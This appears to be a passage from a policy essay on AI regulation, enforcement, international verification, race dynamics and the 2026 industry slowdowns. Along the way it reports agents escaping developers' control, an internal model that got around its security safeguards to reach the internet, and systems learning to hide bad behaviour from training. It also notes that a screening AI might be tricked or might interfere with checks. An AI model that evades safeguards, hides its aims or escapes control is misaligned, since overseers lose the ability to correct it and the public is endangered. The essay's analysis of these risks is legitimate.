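The researchers removed the later corrections and gave the original rules to a small open-weight model, without asking it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans for doing well under the rules, a second AI model scored the results, and the training rewarded plans that scored highly. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule to close it and let the model try again.

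On average, the model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes in each setting. Training explains only a little of this, because the untrained model found 53.75 per cent when asked for many plans. The cases were real scandals and reforms, so the model may have read about some of them before. It also worked in a simplified simulation, where nobody could sue or change the rules halfway through a plan. Still, closing one loophole tended to push the model towards subtler ones, and this process did not stabilise.

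Other researchers have found signs of the same ability in tax law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a language model came up with a tax strategy that appeared to be new.

Lawmakers can use the same tools to look for loopholes before they pass a law. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that simulates tax planning to help them find weaknesses, although its language models were still poor at turning legal text into formal rules. If a search finds 61 per cent of the loopholes in a draft that has 20, about eight remain. A company using the same model may also miss those eight, which would make the search more useful than the percentage alone indicates. This advantage disappears when a better model comes out, because a company can search again the same day, while amending the law may take years.

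Broad duties leave fewer gaps than lists of forbidden acts. A law can require developers to take reasonable care, for example, or forbid unfair business practices. Many countries already have general anti-abuse rules in tax law, which let courts disregard arrangements that mainly serve to avoid tax. But an honest developer can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Precise rules for common situations would reduce this uncertainty, and a broad duty could cover what those rules omit.

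A broad duty is of little use if nobody outside the company knows what the company is doing. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and employees can report violations to it anonymously. A report from an engineer who knows that the company is calling a finished product a "test" may be more useful than a better definition of testing.

### Regulators that do not enforce

Rules also need someone willing to enforce them. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three groups, each of which copies whatever has worked best for its members. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Let x be the share of users who adopt AI and z the share of regulators who enforce. Safety pays for a developer when

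x × z × penalty > cost of safety

With the penalty set at 1.5 and the cost at 0.5, x × z must be above a third. But regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so they all stop enforcing, and z falls to zero. A larger penalty makes no difference because nobody imposes it.

One of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues tried was to pay regulators for catching unsafe developers. In one of their examples, enforcement costs 0.5 and catching an unsafe developer brings a net reward of 1.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers behave well, regulators catch too few unsafe ones to justify enforcement, so they relax it, unsafe development returns and the cycle repeats.

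The other remedy was to let users see how well regulators had performed and refuse AI systems overseen by bad ones. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding, which is worth 4 in the model. This makes enforcement that costs 0.5 worthwhile for the regulator as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt AI, even if every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, users' vigilance is not enough. The cost could well be high for frontier models, since regulators have to compete with developers for experts and computing power. Alalawi and colleagues therefore suggest that governments pay for more of their own testing.

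Like these careful users, a hospital or bank could buy only AI systems that a good regulator has inspected. The model fits actors who ignore the rules less well, because it assumes that an unsafe system harms its user. Someone who expects it to harm strangers instead has no reason to insist on good regulation, and a hacker may prefer a system that no regulator has seen.

Europe's regulators also have practical problems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for the Act, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents takes technical expertise that governments struggle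 to afford, and that splitting the work between the AI Office and national authorities could delay a response.

Foreign governments can pressure regulators too. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Commissioners who fear a trade war may be more lenient than the law allows. This is partly why a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged them to use the new powers early, before developers got used to going unpunished.

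### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026 will test how far laws not written for AI apply to AI developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that the testing environment was flawed.

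These broad laws may cover conduct that the newer AI laws do not. California's AI law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in July. The nuisance claim does not require death or injury. The court is asked to weigh the possible harm of unsafe testing against its value to society.

The lawsuit could cost OpenAI very little or a great deal, depending on how a court counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, much less than such a company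 earns in a day. But the state also says that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and a court could count each misleading message separately. California's courts counted this way in a case about the marketing of surgical mesh and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

California also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking the profits would address the weakness of a fixed fine, but it would be hard to calculate what OpenAI earned from a careless test of a model it never sold. An order to test more safely might have a greater effect, and OpenAI could face further penalties for disobeying it.

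The state may not win, because American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California courts held paint makers liable for lead paint in people's homes, while Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment over opioid painkillers. OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and lists the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

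That complaint has some merit. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 incidents, and a company that had looked less carefully or kept quiet would have given the state less evidence. If disclosure mainly leads to lawsuits, other developers may investigate less. Courts can reduce this problem by counting voluntary disclosure toward a lower penalty and concealment toward a higher one.

### The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

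The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, the agency plans to demand information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and to question their executives. It also wants information from METR, one of the organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents "break loose", and argues that developers or users can be responsible for what agents do. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

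The FTC can investigate unfair and deceptive practices in most industries, so it did not need a new AI law. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It usually obtains an order that requires the company to make changes, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. A developer could therefore have one serious accident before it faced a large federal fine.

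A day before the FTC's announcement, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes it as a voluntary pledge to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The accord led to no new regulation, and a company that doesn't sign faces no penalty.

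Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells customers that it has certain safeguards, the FTC or a state can accuse it of deception. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on this argument. The risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, and it does not affect developers who promise nothing. The accord therefore mostly binds companies that were already willing to say publicly how they would behave.

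### Could states verify an agreement to limit AI?

National laws cannot stop another government from building a dangerous system. Some researchers therefore want states to agree to halt the most advanced AI development, but no government will stop if it thinks its rivals are secretly continuing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check that others are complying. Scher, who also co-authored Barnett and colleagues' paper on halting dangerous AI, remains unsure how easy this would be.

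Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so an agreement that limited only chips would leave room for progress through better methods. Large training runs are the easiest part to verify because they need big data centres. Research on algorithms is much harder to verify. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

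A secret research group would still struggle to use what it discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so the group would eventually need a large data centre to test them. If inspectors review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, they might catch the group when it tries to use a monitored data centre. This would not work against a state that has secretly built a large data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

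Scher lists 28 possible methods and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. States could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also have the right to search any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has ever used it.

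Whistleblowers become less useful as AI does more of the research. Suppose each person in a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it. With 200 people, the chance that someone does so within a year is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

If AI agents replace all but 20 of them, it falls to about 18 per cent. An agreement signed before AI can do most AI research would therefore be easier to verify than one signed later.

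Known developers would be easier to watch. Inspectors could work inside their offices, as they have in American nuclear power stations since 1978. AI could screen all research code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. But the agreement would then depend on the screening AI, which somebody might trick or which might interfere with the checks itself. Scher also warns that governments could misuse intrusive monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

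### What would happen to a state that cheats?

National authorities could prosecute people who did forbidden research. Scher guesses that after a credible ban, worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. But a government that ran the forbidden project itself would not prosecute its own researchers. Other states could demand an inspection, stop selling it chips, impose sanctions or resume their own development. All of these responses take time, and resuming development would end the agreement.

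Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was about to give the rival overwhelming power, and that fear of sabotage should stop anyone from seeking such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could act without a treaty or its rival's consent, starting with spying and covert interference with training, then moving on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

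The threat works only if carrying it out would be worthwhile. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival's project will succeed, which would cost it D. Sabotage has a probability w of starting a war, which would cost it W. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, it makes sense when

q × D > w × W

If a state would lose as much from a rival's AI project succeeding as from a war, and sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, the state should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. Its rival can't see that estimate. If the rival thinks the estimate is 5 per cent when it is really 15, it will carry on and be attacked. A state may also attack a harmless project because its spies have misunderstood it. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, since a government usually knows whether missiles have hit its cities, but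 no comparable event marks the moment AI becomes decisive. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND (2025) also doubted the nuclear comparison.

Sabotage may not stop a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer could keep copies of its model and code in several places and resume work at another data centre. If it expected an attack, it might also spread its chips out, put them underground and hurry to finish, all of which would make inspections harder.

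Supporters can answer that even a delay of some months could give diplomats time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities. These steps would reduce the danger of a mistake, but they require much of the communication and openness that an agreement would need. The threat of sabotage is most credible against a single huge data centre that satellites can see, which is also the easiest kind for inspectors to find. It is practically useless against a gang that runs a downloaded model on rented servers, because the servers may belong to an innocent company in a friendly country and the gang can rent others the next day.

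## How should those who follow the rules respond?

A developer that follows the rules can't stop everyone who breaks them, so it has to decide how fast to build its own systems. If it hurries, it may cause the accident it fears from others, but if it waits, someone less careful may build them first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, called this the deployment problem. He compared it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

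### The case for staying ahead

Karnofsky assumes that AI could, this century, learn to do nearly everything people do to advance science and technology, and that it would bring its owners enormous profit and power. He adds that such systems may develop dangerous aims of their own. Developers might not notice, because training that penalises bad behaviour could teach a system to hide that behaviour until nobody can stop the system. Some developers would therefore go ahead, either because they saw no danger or because the gains seemed worth the risk. Even if making the systems safe took only 10 per cent more effort, Karnofsky would be nervous, since so many developers might try to build them and some might skip the extra work.

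Cautious companies and governments need enough combined power to contain incautious ones. Karnofsky uses "contain" to mean stopping others from deploying dangerous systems, or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment may require powerful AI, for instance to patch security holes, watch for dangerous projects or speed up safety research. If every cautious developer stopped, incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems. So cautious developers should stay ahead, deploy a system only when confident it is safe, and then deploy it quickly.

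The argument is strong because containment does not have to be certain. Suppose a cautious developer that leads has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster itself. A reckless rival behind it would have a 50 per cent chance, but the leader can contain the rival with probability k. The total risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − k) × 0.5

If k is 80 per cent, the risk is 19 per cent if the cautious developer leads, compared with 50 per cent if it stands aside and nobody contains the rival. Leading is safer whenever k is above about 11 per cent.

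A lot depends on who counts as cautious. Karnofsky himself warns that developers will easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than others'. After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Accident rates measured the same way at each company would be better evidence than the companies' reputations, but outsiders mostly learn about accidents from the companies that had them.

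Anthropic's strategy differs slightly from Karnofsky's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called it a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The strategy can work only on companies that want the same employees and customers, so it wouldn't influence a criminal gang or a foreign army.

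### Followers that depend on the leaders

Karnofsky's argument assumes that rivals would keep going at much the same speed if the leader slowed down, but many of them rely on the leader. They read its published research, train their own models on answers from its models, or use its products through ordinary or stolen accounts. If the leader releases less, they may also slow down, giving others more time to prepare. In the example, standing aside would be safer than leading if the delay cut the rival's risk from 50 to 15 per cent.

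Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, which offers a way to test whether trailing developers depend on access to the leaders' models. If they do, open models should take longer to match the abilities of a withheld model than those of a model already on sale. Researchers would need to compare several withheld and released models, because a single long lag could have other causes. They would also have to measure each lag from the day the leading model first had the ability, and perhaps only its developer knows that date.

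The reply is weaker against a state or large company that does its own research, and against criminals who are happy with last year's open models.

Slower publication also delays safety research that can help everyone who wants to be careful. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest that when findings could also make AI more capable, developers consider sharing them only with groups working to reduce its risks, with national AI safety institutes as go-betweens. This would leave out independent researchers whom the institutes don't know.

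### Predictions that cause a race

The prediction that "others will do it anyway" can be self-fulfilling. AI Safety Fundamentals describes how a developer that expects its rival to be reckless will cut corners to win, which gives the rival a reason to cut more. A developer might foresee this and hold back, or it might cut corners anyway because it bets that the rival won't respond or wants to look determined before a negotiation.

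Suppose the rival in the example is in fact careful, with only a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that believes the figure is 50 per cent will choose to lead, and the total risk will be about 11 per cent. If it stood aside, the risk would be 5 per cent. The rival may be making the same mistake about the developer. Unlike the cautious and reckless teams in the earlier example, both sides here are careful until they act on their fear of each other.

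A race that starts from a mistaken belief may continue after people discover the mistake. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By that time the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

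The blogger thezvi makes a related objection to Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that the company, by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set a good example, encourages others to race there too. This is hard to check from outside, because competitors would probably have raced OpenAI and Google even if Anthropic had never existed. Internal records would help, particularly any showing that a company brought forward a training run after a rival's release or relaxed its schedule after a rival's delay. The online race experiment, in which people often copied unsafe play, is only indirect evidence.

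Some rivals are real, however. Criminals already attack companies with AI agents, and they would not stop if they heard that OpenAI had. The objection applies best to a few large developers that watch one another closely. These developers need assurance, which AI Safety Fundamentals defines as a credible way to show one another that they are not building overly risky AI. Inspections and other ways of enforcing an agreement could provide some of it.

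### What a lead is for

A lead reduces danger only if the leader uses the extra months to prepare. If it spends them all on the next product, it may have almost no means of containing a reckless rival when one arrives. With k at 5 per cent, the risk in the example is about 53 per cent, slightly higher than if the developer had stood aside.

Even money spent on safety can be wasted or do harm. Guest and colleagues point out that training a model to do what its developer wants makes it more useful as well as safer, so companies already have a reason to pay for much of this work. They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit but still too dangerous for everyone else. This is the gap between the two break-even rates calculated earlier. A partial improvement can move a system into the valley by making it just reliable enough to sell.

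A more obedient model is also a better tool for anyone who wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem, where the principal is whoever the AI obeys. A cautious developer that makes its model more reliable therefore also needs to protect the weights, or the improvement may benefit someone who steals them.

Outsiders could judge whether a company is using its lead for safety by looking at the computing power and staff it gives to safety work, how long it holds back finished models, and what it learns or repairs in that time. Anthropic has published some of this information. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000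 internal vulnerabilities. These figures measure effort and don't show how much harder its weights have become to steal.

### The slowdown of 2026

In June 2026, Scientific American reported that Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The leading labs would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down. Like the windfall clause, a promise to slow down fails if a single competitor does not join.

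By August, the AI companies seemed to have slowed somewhat without any agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Unlike racing drivers, though, the AI companies had no officials to punish overtaking. Siegler also mentioned "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter and a phrase Amodei soon adopted.

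On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement might be difficult. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is slowing down out of caution or because it lacks capacity.

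Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

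Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman made the same commitment that day and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said Amodei was right. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

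This counts against the claim that rivals never follow a cautious company, but making a promise is easier than accepting a delay. Thezvi writes that the labs have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

Both companies also delayed training, for different reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, so its delay doesn't show that one company will slow down because another has. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, and the company said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, from November until at least January.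 It wanted to protect its weights better and improve how it controls the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for any new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training it, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that a company would have to show it had reliable protections for one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI wants the whole industry to share these rules so that careful companies don't lose to those that ignore the risks. It did not say what should happen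 to a company that breaks them.

The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with both men about slowing down. Nvidia would probably lose orders in a slowdown. President Trump was sceptical too. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down might be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A company can avoid this problem by slowing down alone, but it then bears the whole burden.

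### How much did the delays cost?

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay. He says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks would be 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

But Anthropic kept doing other research during the delay, so it may lose much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones. The results range widely, and the table shows the middle estimates.

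| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates assume that the waits continue the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland's only estimate for the six-week delay in pretraining is that dangerous capabilities would arrive just two or three days later, which he thinks is slightly too low.

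If he is roughly right, the pause did little to slow the frontier, so its main benefit would be better protection of the weights. Anthropic also lost little of its lead, which weakens the excuse that a company can't stop a training run for security work without falling too far behind.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the delay. The post accepts that something was delayed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose on the day of Amodei's second essay, although their addition to a major index may explain part of the rise. Investors didn't seem to think the delay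 would hurt the company much.

The 2026 delays are therefore a weak test of whether careful developers can slow down without falling too far behind rivals. The delays were short, the companies chose the terms, and none of these accounts describes a Chinese developer slowing down in response. A longer delay with a date that evaluators recorded in advance would be more informative, especially if they could see what rivals did.

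Supporters of a slowdown disagree most about China. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to preserve the American lead by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of models. Thezvi thinks the lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refuses, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it safely can.

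By Amodei's figures, the United States can't gain the full year or two he wants just by using up its lead. If it is 6 to 12 months ahead, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because of the restrictions. A shorter delay could still help, since a few months may be enough to fix a known security problem, but a plan that needs years of research has to include China.

### Time for defenders

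A cautious developer can also use its lead to prepare other people. In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, wrote about what she called "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Toner argued that trying to stop the spread of AI permanently would take ever more intrusive controls, because each ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She argued that society should instead use the buffer to make the ability less dangerous by the time everyone has it.

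For hacking, the buffer is about four to seven months if it matches the lag of open models. A developer can lengthen the buffer by keeping a model off the market and letting defenders use it first. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, early access to Mythos. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities during its preview. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also uses AI to test software for vulnerabilities.

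Early access partly answers the objection to staying ahead, because the leader uses its lead to help people outside the company. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws an AI model finds is a poor guide to how many are still open.

Some of the repair work can already be automated. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, finished a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws that organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Current models would probably do better, but 27 flaws remained unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. The contest also left out the step in which a program's developers decide whether to trust a stranger's repair.

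That step can be slow, because many widely used programs have only a few volunteers maintaining them. In January 2026, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws after people submitted too many worthless AI-written ones. AI developers who give defenders a powerful model could help by sending a tested fix with each report, or by paying people to review the fixes.

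Installation has been slower still. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, for flaws attackers were known to exploit, organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half the affected systems. The median time before mass exploitation appeared on the internet was five days. If owners fixed a constant share of the remaining systems each day, about 94 per cent would still be vulnerable on day five. These figures are from before attackers had frameworks like exploit_agent, which turn patches into attacks. Publishing a patch can therefore put users who are slow to install it in more danger for a while.

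No published measurement seems to show whether Glasswing or Daybreak has reduced successful attacks. The Blaze describes a record number of newly reported software flaws in 2026, but that number rises whether defenders or attackers find the flaws. JPMorgan Chase suffered a cyberattack in November despite its early access, though nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. One attack is also weak evidence about a programme meant to fix software that many companies use. It would be more useful to know how many of the flaws found by Mythos have patches, how many systems have installed them, and how often attackers later tried to exploit the same flaws.

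Large banks and software companies have security teams that can use a frontier model, but the online shops that the Cairn hacker attacked probably don't. These shops benefit mainly if their suppliers fix the software and install the update for them. A developer that wants to protect them would do more by partnering with a few suppliers of common software than by giving every shop its own AI agent. Wider access would also make it easier for an attacker to get the model under a false identity.

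Other dangers need different preparations, some of which take much longer than seven months. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences fairly soon, but stockpiling protective equipment or developing vaccines may take years. There is no equivalent of a software patch for voters who have believed a false message. The longer the preparation takes, the stronger the case for delaying the ability, since defenders can't make up for a late start by working faster after the model is public.
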